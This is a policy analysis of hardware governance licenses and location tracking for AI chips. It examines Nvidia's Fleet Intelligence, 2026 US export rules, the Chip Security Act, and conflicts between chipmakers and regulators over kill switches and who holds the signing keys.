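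If an H200 sold for $25,000, a 25 percent fee would be $6,250, more than 50 times what the regulator in the example would spend on security. The government could use some of that money to pay for locks. Charging the same fee for every chip would give chipmakers no reason to make their chips more secure, but the government could charge 24 percent for chips with an approved lock, which would save the chipmaker $250 a chip.

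The most direct method is to mandate locks on every chip. The chipmaker would pay at first and then pass on some of the cost to customers. A mandate also prevents American rivals from saving money by leaving out the lock, although foreign companies might still do so. But a chipmaker that gains nothing from the lock will look for the cheapest one that complies, so the regulator would need to test the lock's strength.

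rebuilding.tech opposes a general mandate because it could force companies to use mechanisms that don't yet work well. It makes an exception for location checks, which it considers well understood. The Chip Security Act likewise concentrates on location.

For chips that customers already own, Petrie suggests cheaper forms of pressure. A government that can't require owners to install the new firmware could make it a condition of keeping their presumption of approval for future purchases. A chipmaker could make the update a condition of the warranty. Owners would then accept the license to keep those benefits, without being paid.

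### What the H200 rule required

The H200 sales gave the US government an opportunity to exchange market access for chip security. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance to users in China and Macau. To qualify, an exporter had to meet conditions that included the following:

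- The chip's computing power and memory speed had to be below fixed limits.
- The total computing power of the exported chips could be no more than half of what the company had shipped to American customers for the same product.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment before it left the country.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, and the exporter had to describe the physical security at the buyer's site.

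None of these conditions required a governance license or any other lock on the chip. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security said testing would verify the chips' "performance and security". But the rule requires laboratories to check computing power, memory speed, memory capacity and the speed of connections to other chips. The security measures it describes apply to the buyer's premises and customers.

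BIS therefore offered chipmakers something valuable, but in return it asked for weaker chips, priority for American customers and information about buyers. Adding a condition on chip security might not have been difficult, since a laboratory already had to examine a sample of each shipment and could also have checked that the firmware required a license. BIS can still ask for more in individual cases, but a chipmaker can't plan a new design around a condition that BIS hasn't published.

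The government may not have wanted to slow sales by asking for more. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales more quickly. If that is correct, chipmakers had little reason to try to win approval by offering a lock.

Location checks came closer to a condition on chip security. BIS had made some approvals for foreign data centers depend on the applicant's ability to verify that chips hadn't left the intended country, and it named signals from the chips as one way to do this. According to rebuilding.tech, this is the most concrete recent example of a conditional export control. But these approvals were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, so the condition probably had little effect on how chipmakers designed their products. It also covered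 only a chip's location and didn't require a way to turn the chip off.

### The November 2026 rule

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule covering customers who use chips without importing them. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using data centers in other countries.

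According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter now needs an export license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides more than roughly the computing power of 760 H100s to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires export licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might divert the chips, but it excludes many sales to companies with American headquarters.

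None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists depends on security features in the chip, even though the rule deals with the situation for which CNAS and rebuilding.tech had proposed conditional licensing. rebuilding.tech had named four of the five countries as smuggling risks. BIS could have made exports easier for chips with a lock, but it based the exclusion on where the buyer has its headquarters.

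A governance license could help enforce the new rule, but it wouldn't detect a forbidden customer by itself. A chip in Malaysia with a valid license works equally well for a local company and for a Chinese company that connects over the internet. The regulator would need records from the data center and could then refuse to renew the licenses of an operator that broke the rules.

The new restrictions also give BIS more to offer chipmakers. It could exempt locked chips from the license requirement in the five countries, which would make a lock worth building even for a company that never sells a feature license.

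## Would commercial locks make governance licenses seem normal?

Commercial locks might make governance licenses seem less strange, even if they don't help pay for them. The effect is probably small for engineers, who already build similar parts, and close to zero for buyers, who have never agreed to let a regulator stop their chips. The closest real test is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025 and began requiring for some foreign customers in November 2026. It checks chips' authenticity and location but can't stop them from running.

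A governance license could seem normal in at least three ways:

- Engineers already build the parts it needs.
- Buyers already agree to similar terms.
- Officials already believe it would work.

A commercial lock can help with one of these without helping with the others. For example, Intel's engineers built a working license system for On Demand, but few customers seem to have wanted it.

### What engineers already build

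CNAS notes that some businesses already use operating licenses, and that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the features a governance license needs. One of its examples is the Trusted Platform Module, a security device that many multiplayer games use to prevent cheating. A games company has to trust a computer whose owner may want to cheat, and a regulator has a similar problem with the owner of a data center.

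Existing products make a governance license easier to propose inside a chip company, because engineers know how to build the parts and managers can estimate the cost. But this familiarity comes mostly from security products, not feature licenses.

Familiarity with commercial locks could also make people overconfident about the security of governance licenses. A games company can tolerate some cheating, so its security doesn't have to be as good as a regulator's. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips, which would help show how much work remains.

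### What buyers have agreed to

Buyers of AI chips already accept a lot of control by the seller. Nvidia sells GPUs as AI accelerators, and its virtual GPU software slows down users who don't have a license. According to a report relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), neoclouds, which are newer companies that rent out AI chips, must give Nvidia a list of their customers and say how much capacity each one needs before it allocates them any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data center falls behind schedule.

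Some evidence suggests that buyers would object less to locks if locks were more common. In the experiments on fairness, people rated a degraded phone as less unfair when they read that the practice was common in the industry.

But a buyer who pays for an extra feature hasn't agreed that a third party may stop the whole machine. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 accelerators that each earn $2 an hour, and a licensed feature adds 20 cents an hour to each. If the vendor mistakenly switches off the feature for a day, the company loses $48,000, but it loses $528,000 if a regulator mistakenly refuses to renew the governance licenses for a day, because the accelerators stop entirely.

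The company also has less protection against the regulator than against a vendor. A vendor that makes this mistake may lose a customer and owe compensation under its contract. A regulator isn't trying to sell the company anything, and it might refuse renewal over a diplomatic dispute that doesn't involve the company. Foreign buyers would have the most reason to worry about this if an American agency approved the licenses.

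Nvidia seems to think its customers care about the difference between a commercial lock and a kill switch. When it announced its monitoring service in December 2025, it assured them that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. It would have had little reason to say so if customers saw a kill switch as an ordinary feature.

Resentment of one kind of lock could also spread to the other. If a vendor and a regulator shared a lock, customers might suspect that the governance license was an excuse to charge for renewals, or that the feature license let a government watch them. No one seems to have studied whether this happens. Researchers could tell a random half of a group of data-center chip buyers that the chipmaker uses the same lock to sell features, then ask the whole group to judge a governance license.

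### How Fleet Intelligence became a requirement

Nvidia first offered the service as something data-center operators could choose to install to save power, spot overheating and find failing parts before they caused trouble. It also advertised GPU Health, apparently an earlier name for the same service, as a way to increase the time chips spend working.

The general release came in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. In the announcement, Nvidia again focused on reliability and didn't mention smuggling or export controls. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised the tool for catching failures and giving early warning of others.

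The first report of a requirement came on November 6. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Ten days later, the US Commerce Department announced its new rule on remote access to AI chips. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, then relayed a report that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had stopped.

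On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, to help combat smuggling. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites and created a chief compliance officer role.

Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. He described Fleet Intelligence as a new technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia had promoted the tool in May as a way to keep chips working, and Huang was now using it to defend the company before Congress.

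### What the tool checks

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on the computers that contain the chips. The agent collects information and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia's description of the May release, it checks whether a chip is genuine in four steps:

1. The agent asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The chip signs the measurements, using a certificate that Nvidia can trace back to its own keys.
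3. The agent sends them to an Nvidia server, which compares them with the values that an unaltered chip should produce.
4. The server returns a pass or a fail, and the customer sees the result on a dashboard.

The service repeats this check every day, or whenever the customer asks. The check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but it can't verify them this way.

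A genuine chip could still be in the wrong country, so the tool has to establish location separately. Nvidia's November announcement doesn't explain how. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses communication delays and data from the servers.

The delay in a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be, because a signal in an optical fibre travels only about 200 km in a millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds can be no more than 200 km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, China, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

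Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Georgetown University research center's estimate that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centers in the same city. The article also reports that a well-resourced smuggler might be able to fake a chip's location. Even an accurate location wouldn't show who was using the chip.

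The tool sends data to both the customer and Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects. The data include power use, temperature, network activity and how busy each chip is. Customers can turn the results into reports, and Nvidia says they can use the tool to verify their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

Voltgrid News points out that in its November announcement, Nvidia didn't say when neoclouds must comply, which generations of chips the requirement covers, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether BIS will receive data outside audits. Nvidia also didn't say how many chips it has sold in total, so nobody can tell what share 100,000 represents. The share can't be large, since Nvidia's agreement with Amazon alone covers 2 million accelerators.

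Fleet Intelligence verifies chips but doesn't authorize them to run, so it is not a governance license. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that Nvidia couldn't use the software to switch off its chips, even if it found them in China. A smuggler could remove the software agent. The missing reports might make Nvidia suspicious, but the chips would keep working.

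The requirement may get buyers used to reporting where their chips are, but it doesn't test whether they would accept a chip that a regulator can stop.

### Commercial habit or political pressure?

Ordinary commercial practice helps explain why Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud and says it used what it learned there to build the tool. Customers wanted fewer faults, and Nvidia already had most of the necessary software.

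Pressure from Congress and smuggling cases better explains why Nvidia made the tool compulsory than the benefit of fewer faults does. An American cloud company gains as much from fewer faults as a foreign one, but Nvidia requires the tool only outside the United States. Nvidia says the requirement is meant to prevent smuggling and diversion, and the first customers affected were in the region where American officials were most worried about both.

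The timing also fits, since the requirement came amid growing scrutiny of Nvidia's compliance with export controls, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). At the Senate hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

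The hearing can't have been the only cause, though, because Bloomberg's report about Southeast Asia came almost four weeks earlier. Smuggling may have influenced the tool from the start. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in June 2025, six months before Nvidia announced the monitoring service. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia look at some of the boxes during inspections, though he said he believed the company had not diverted chips to China. Software that reports where chips are would clearly be useful to a chipmaker that has had trouble with inspections.

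Political pressure also gave Nvidia and its partners a commercial reason to adopt the tool. Under the November rule, companies need an export license to ship advanced chips to five countries, so anything that helps them get approval could increase sales. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules were "another hurdle" and that his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approved.

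This is only one seller's view, but it suggests that companies may accept monitoring because they want the chips, whether or not they are used to being monitored. A government could probably win some acceptance of governance licenses the same way, even before feature licenses become common.

Better evidence could show how much each explanation matters:

| Evidence | What commercial habit would predict | What political pressure would predict |
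|---|---|---|
| Who has to use the tool | Customers everywhere | Customers where officials suspect smuggling |
| Chips enrolled before the requirement | Most of the 100,000 | Few, with a rapid rise afterwards |
| Nvidia's internal plans | An early plan to require the tool for reliability | A plan that followed inquiries or new rules |
| What Nvidia does if export rules loosen | Keeps the requirement | Drops it |

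So far only the first of these is public, and it favours political pressure. The internal plans may also become public, since Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its documents and correspondence.

Nvidia described the service as optional in December 2025 and announced less than a year later that some customers would have to use it. Whatever the reason for the change, it could make buyers more suspicious of the next commercial tool. A neocloud told that a license lock is optional may now reasonably expect it to become compulsory.

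### What officials believe

Fleet Intelligence has probably done more to persuade officials than to persuade buyers, at least about tracking. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is harder to defend now that Nvidia requires its own customers to verify location.

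Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia had already told him in private that tracking was possible. He said Nvidia never put this in writing, but its representatives' reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays the magazine's report.

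Foster now plans to go further. He told the magazine he would propose a law in the new year requiring licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. This sounds like a governance license. Nothing in his account suggests that feature licenses persuaded him, and his confidence about tracking came from talking to Nvidia's technical staff.

Supporters of such a law could cite Intel's On Demand as proof that a processor can check a signed license, and opponents could reply that Intel abandoned it. Fleet Intelligence doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because a tracking error produces a false report that someone can investigate, while a licensing error can shut down a data center that has followed the rules.

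A trial of real governance licenses would be more informative. CNAS proposed something similar, using firmware updates to add early versions to chips already due for export to places with a high risk of smuggling. If 5,000 chips renewed their licenses every week for a year, there would be 260,000 renewals. If none failed, and failures were independent, officials could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 renewal in 87,000 would fail. At that rate, a million chips could still have about 600 wrongful stoppages a year. The trial might also miss a rare failure of the licensing server, which could stop thousands of chips at once.

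## Where do the interests of chipmaker and regulator conflict?

A chipmaker earns money by letting customers use its chips, but a regulator sometimes has to prevent that use. This conflict affects who can buy chips, who controls the keys, and whether foreign customers trust the product. Most of the public evidence of it concerns tracking, because the main chip-security bill in Congress would require companies to detect smuggled chips, not to switch them off. Nvidia opposed tracking requirements in 2025 and accepted a form of tracking by the end of 2026, but has given no sign of accepting a kill switch.

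### Refusing a willing buyer

A vendor will normally sell a feature license to anyone who pays. Suppose a customer with 10,000 chips pays $500 a year per chip to renew its licenses. Refusing to renew them would cost the vendor $5 million a year, and probably some future chip sales. A regulator who found that the customer was renting chips to a forbidden company would want the vendor to refuse anyway.

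The interests of the vendor and the regulator differ more over smuggling than over broken locks. Someone who breaks a commercial lock deprives the vendor of revenue, so the vendor, like the regulator, wants the lock to hold. But a smuggler who pays full price and ships the chip to China has given the vendor a sale, and the vendor may prefer not to investigate. According to CSIS, the May 2025 version of the Chip Security Act would require exporters to report any credible evidence that someone had diverted their chips.

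Customers would also want to store licenses in case the system that issues them fails. A vendor would gladly sell them several years' worth. But an owner with a year of unused licenses could keep running its chips for a year after the regulator refused to issue more. Petrie therefore suggests requiring chips to prove they have used their old licenses before the regulator grants new ones.

A regulator might even withhold licenses from customers who had followed every rule, and no vendor would design a commercial license for that purpose. Petrie suggests delaying licenses more broadly if someone discovers very dangerous capabilities in a leading AI system. If such a delay idled a million chips that each earned $2 an hour, their owners would lose $48 million a day.

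A regulator would probably approve most renewals, and chipmakers already have to turn away buyers who can't get an export license. The chip shortage also reduces the revenue a chipmaker loses from a refusal, since another customer will buy the chips. But a customer who has already paid for chips that no longer run may want a refund.

### Foreign customers and closed markets

A foreign company may not want to depend on a chip that an American agency can disable. CSIS warns that even tracking chips could lead governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and Europe to look for other suppliers. It thinks chipmakers in countries such as France, Germany and Israel could benefit because customers would see their products as less political, even if they weren't better.

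CSIS compares this to the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have cancelled or reconsidered purchases, partly because they worry that the US could control the jet through its software. But cost was another reason, so the comparison doesn't show how many buyers a lock alone would drive away.

Another example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency (NSA) backed in the 1990s and that would have given the government access to the keys. According to CSIS, European and Asian companies responded by advertising alternatives that offered more privacy, and American companies lost business. A governance license would also require foreign customers to trust an American agency, though it wouldn't let the government read anyone's data.

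Petrie replies that licensing might let chipmakers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. A chipmaker that sells a million chips abroad each year would lose 20,000 sales if a lock reduced them by 2 percent. It would make more money overall if the lock allowed more than 20,000 equally profitable sales elsewhere.

The largest closed market is China, where this argument holds only if the United States allows the sales, perhaps through the export market commitments that CNAS proposed, and China accepts chips that an American regulator could disable. Neither seems likely at the moment. The argument is stronger for countries such as Malaysia, where the November 2026 rule made exports harder and at least one seller of Nvidia hardware says it would accept tracking in return for easier approval.

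A chipmaker is also less likely to lose customers during a shortage, because a buyer who rejects an American chip may struggle to find a good substitute. That could change before the chipmaker finishes designing a lock, and customers who have moved their software to another company's chips might not come back.

### Who should hold the keys?

Petrie argues that chipmakers probably shouldn't decide who gets a governance license, because they have a conflict of interest. For example, they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. In his plan, the regulator makes the decision and signs the license, and the chipmaker may then deliver it.

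This doesn't remove the chipmaker's power. In Petrie's design, the chip checks licenses with a key stored in its firmware, and the chipmaker signs the firmware. The chipmaker could release a version that accepted someone else's licenses or didn't check for them at all. Petrie warns that a thief with the chipmaker's signing key, or an employee who planted a back door, could do something similar. Chips can report which firmware they are running, but the regulator would still need someone independent to examine each version.

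The opposite worry is that a government would misuse its control, for example by refusing licenses to put pressure on another country or by favouring its own companies. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds, mainly so that one stolen key isn't enough to forge a license. The number of signatures required also affects how easily one government can stop a chip.

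Suppose there are three regulators. Each has a 10 percent chance of refusing an honest owner for political reasons and a 1 percent chance of losing its key to thieves, and these events are independent.

| Signatures needed | Chance of blocking an honest owner | Chance that thieves can forge a license |
|---|---|---|
| The only regulator's | 10% | 1% |
| All three regulators' | 27.1% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 0.03% |

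Requiring all three makes forgery extremely unlikely but lets any one government stop the chip. Requiring two reduces both risks. But close allies might refuse the same owner for the same reason, in which case a second regulator would provide little protection.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one option for rival groups of countries that don't trust each other's hardware. Each chip would have two security processors, one from each group, and would lock if their outputs didn't match. This would prevent either group from secretly permitting something the other had forbidden. But either group could stop the chip by making its processor disagree, so the design wouldn't reassure a customer whose main fear was a shutdown.

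Each group could also build the security hardware for the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for a tamper-resistant case but not for the processor that checks licenses, because its makers could plant flaws that let them restrict the other side's chips. For the processor, Aarne and Petrie would prefer an open design that experts from many countries could examine. They cite long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, which helps explain why one government's promise might not be enough.

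### Raising rivals' costs

A mandate could help a dominant chipmaker by costing its smaller rivals more per chip. CSIS estimates that location checks would need a firmware update and a network of 100 to 500 trusted servers costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the top of that range, a company selling 5 million chips a year would pay $2.50 per chip, and one selling 25,000 would pay $500.

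Companies could avoid most of this difference by sharing the servers, but sharing the security hardware on the chip would be harder. Aarne and Petrie note that commercial designs often depend on the manufacturer's other proprietary systems, so a government can't easily require competitors to copy them. If a regulator adopted Nvidia's system as its standard, other companies might have to redesign their chips or pay Nvidia for access. A public standard would avoid this, and Aarne and Petrie name several open-source security projects that could contribute to one.

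There is little sign that Nvidia wanted a mandate for this reason. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, and Nvidia urged policymakers to abandon such proposals. Nvidia might still benefit if the act becomes law, because it already has a working tool, Fleet Intelligence.

### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

The clearest example of a foreign government objecting to a possible lock involves the H20, a weaker accelerator that Nvidia designed for China. In July 2025, a few weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to answer questions about security risks. The regulators cited unnamed American experts who said that Nvidia had mature technology to track chips and disable them remotely. They also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking (Fortune,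 2025).

About a week later, Nvidia published a statement in English and Chinese. According to the website 3DTested, the company said its chips had no kill switches, back doors or spyware. It also urged American policymakers to drop proposals to build tracking or disabling features into hardware, calling them a "gift to hackers and hostile actors".

Chinese regulators didn't publish evidence of a kill switch in the H20. The tracking bill caused Nvidia trouble in China even though Congress hadn't passed it. But the Chinese government was trying to build up its own chipmakers, which gave it a reason to encourage doubts about American chips. Its complaint is therefore better evidence of how it would respond to a governance license than of what ordinary Chinese buyers want.

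Nvidia's security argument has some merit. A feature that can stop thousands of chips is an attractive target, and hardware flaws can be difficult to repair. Petrie's design avoids part of the danger because the chip stops only when its allowance runs out, so there is no remote shutdown command for a hacker to send. An attacker could still try to steal a signing key or disable the system that issues licenses. If that system went down, owners without a stock of licenses would soon find their chips stopped.

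### The Chip Security Act

In 2025, before the bill existed, Representative Bill Foster told Reuters that he planned to have regulators write rules to require tracking and rules to prevent chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. The second kind would have been close to a governance license.

The bill that Foster and seven other House members introduced on 15 May 2025 would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It didn't include the rule about starting up. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. According to CSIS, that draft avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

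The draft did leave room for stronger measures. It told the Commerce and Defense Departments to study additional mechanisms, including protection against tampering and ways to slow a chip down. By March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version, the schedule had become much longer. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, compared the two texts:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
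|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring basic security mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| Deadline for rules on reporting suspected diversion | 180 days | One year |
| Deadline for the study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| If the study supports stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

Commerce would have up to two years after the study to require stronger mechanisms, so they might not arrive until four years after the act became law. Rehman suspects that industry pressure caused the delays. This is plausible, since in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the trade group TechNet asked the House committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements and to have experts study their feasibility first, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

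Some of the practical objections were reasonable. CSIS points out that many data centers have little or no internet access, and that large cloud companies don't run all their chips at once, so a missing signal doesn't prove that a chip is missing. It adds that major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years, far longer than the original deadline. The March version addresses much of this by letting Commerce choose on-site audits instead of location signals, since an inspector can count chips that are switched off or disconnected.

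The industry association still described the mandates as "potentially infeasible" that month, although Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence three months earlier. Nvidia had confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

Foster says Nvidia privately said it could comply, which makes the objection look even weaker. According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, he didn't ask Nvidia's representatives why the company wasn't adopting such measures voluntarily. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, but the company's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers is consistent with it.

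The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that Nvidia had also called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already worked on the H100. It complained that trade associations wanted the technology proven at global scale before anyone could require it. The complaint is fair, because companies had little reason to provide that proof voluntarily. But a prototype doesn't show how well the system would resist a determined smuggler.

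In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill. Chow (2026) reported the Chinese government's objection in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

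*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed. The chip measures have a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but the final text was still to come on 4 December.

Faisal quotes Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, as saying that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to. A tag can reveal a smuggled chip but can't stop it from running, so passing the act wouldn't create governance licenses.

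One of the other measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal mentions no exception for chips with a lock. Without one, chipmakers would lose, during the ban, the main reward Petrie hoped might persuade them to build governance licenses.

### What the remote-access rules change

The Commerce Department rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 restrict the use of chips over the internet, which location tracking can't detect. According to Morrison Foerster, the rules also apply when a data center changes its customers after receiving the chips. An operator may then need an export license even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license if they want to continue.

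These rules give a regulator more use for a governance license. If the law covered only a chip's location, a regulator would have no obvious reason to stop a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company was renting. Now the operator may be breaking the law, and withholding licenses could be faster than taking a foreign company to court.

But the lock would be a clumsy way to enforce a limit on renting. Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s and rents 700 to a Chinese company, which is below the rule's threshold of about 760. It then gives that customer another 100 without permission. If the regulator withheld licenses for 100 chips, the operator could keep serving the Chinese customer with 800 of the remaining 9,900. To make sure the operator complied, the regulator would have to threaten to withhold licenses for most of the data center's chips, including those that other customers were using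 legally.

The operator can solve the problem more precisely by closing one customer's account. For companies that obey the law, the rental rules may therefore achieve most of what a governance license would. The license would be most useful against operators that ignored the rules or hid their customers, although the regulator would first have to discover that customers were being hidden. Splitting the work between sites wouldn't necessarily avoid the limit, since the rules count linked data centers together.

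The rules also avoid some of the conflict with chipmakers, because they don't require changes to the chip. NVIDIA said on 30 November that it was applying the rules worldwide and that it supported efforts in Congress to give them a firmer legal basis. The company may lose some demand from cloud companies with Chinese customers, but other buyers are waiting for the same chips.

### Principle, cost or revenue?

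Chipmakers have objected that tracking and locks would be costly, might be insecure, and might reduce foreign sales. The cost objection has the least evidence behind it, at least for tracking. CSIS's highest cost estimate for the server network is tiny beside Nvidia's quarterly revenue of more than $100 billion, and CSIS thinks chipmakers worry more about their position in foreign markets than about the technical cost. A secure governance license would cost more to develop than tracking, so the low cost of tracking doesn't rule out the cost objection to licenses.

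Lost revenue explains Nvidia's behaviour better. In May 2025, when Nvidia still hoped to sell widely in China, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling its AI chips there, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. Nvidia issued its statement against tracking and kill switches in August, when its Chinese sales were at risk. By December 2026, Huang had told senators that smuggling was happening, and Nvidia was requiring some customers to verify their chips' location.

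Over the same period, China became much less important to Nvidia's business. Faisal reports that the company has stopped selling H200s there under license and tells investors to expect no Chinese revenue, though it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. That was about 2 percent of its total revenue. By opposing tracking, Nvidia now protects fewer sales in China and could lose support in Washington.

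Nvidia's position on other export laws also seems to have changed. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he didn't recall the comment. Political pressure grew as Chinese revenue fell, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more, but both would have given Nvidia a business reason to change its position.

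Nvidia may still sincerely object to kill switches. In its August 2025 statement, it opposed tracking in hardware. Fleet Intelligence is software and can't stop a chip, so requiring it doesn't contradict everything Nvidia said. A kill switch would carry a greater security risk than a tracker and would probably put off more customers. Nvidia would therefore oppose one whether it cared mainly about security or about sales, and its actions so far don't show which matters more to it.

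An offer that removed the commercial risk would be a better test. If the government promised valuable export approvals for chips with a governance license, and independent experts found the design secure, a company worried about revenue should become more willing to build it, while one that objected on principle would still refuse. Foster's planned bill on operating licenses could lead to such an offer, but a simple mandate would leave Nvidia with both commercial and principled reasons to object.
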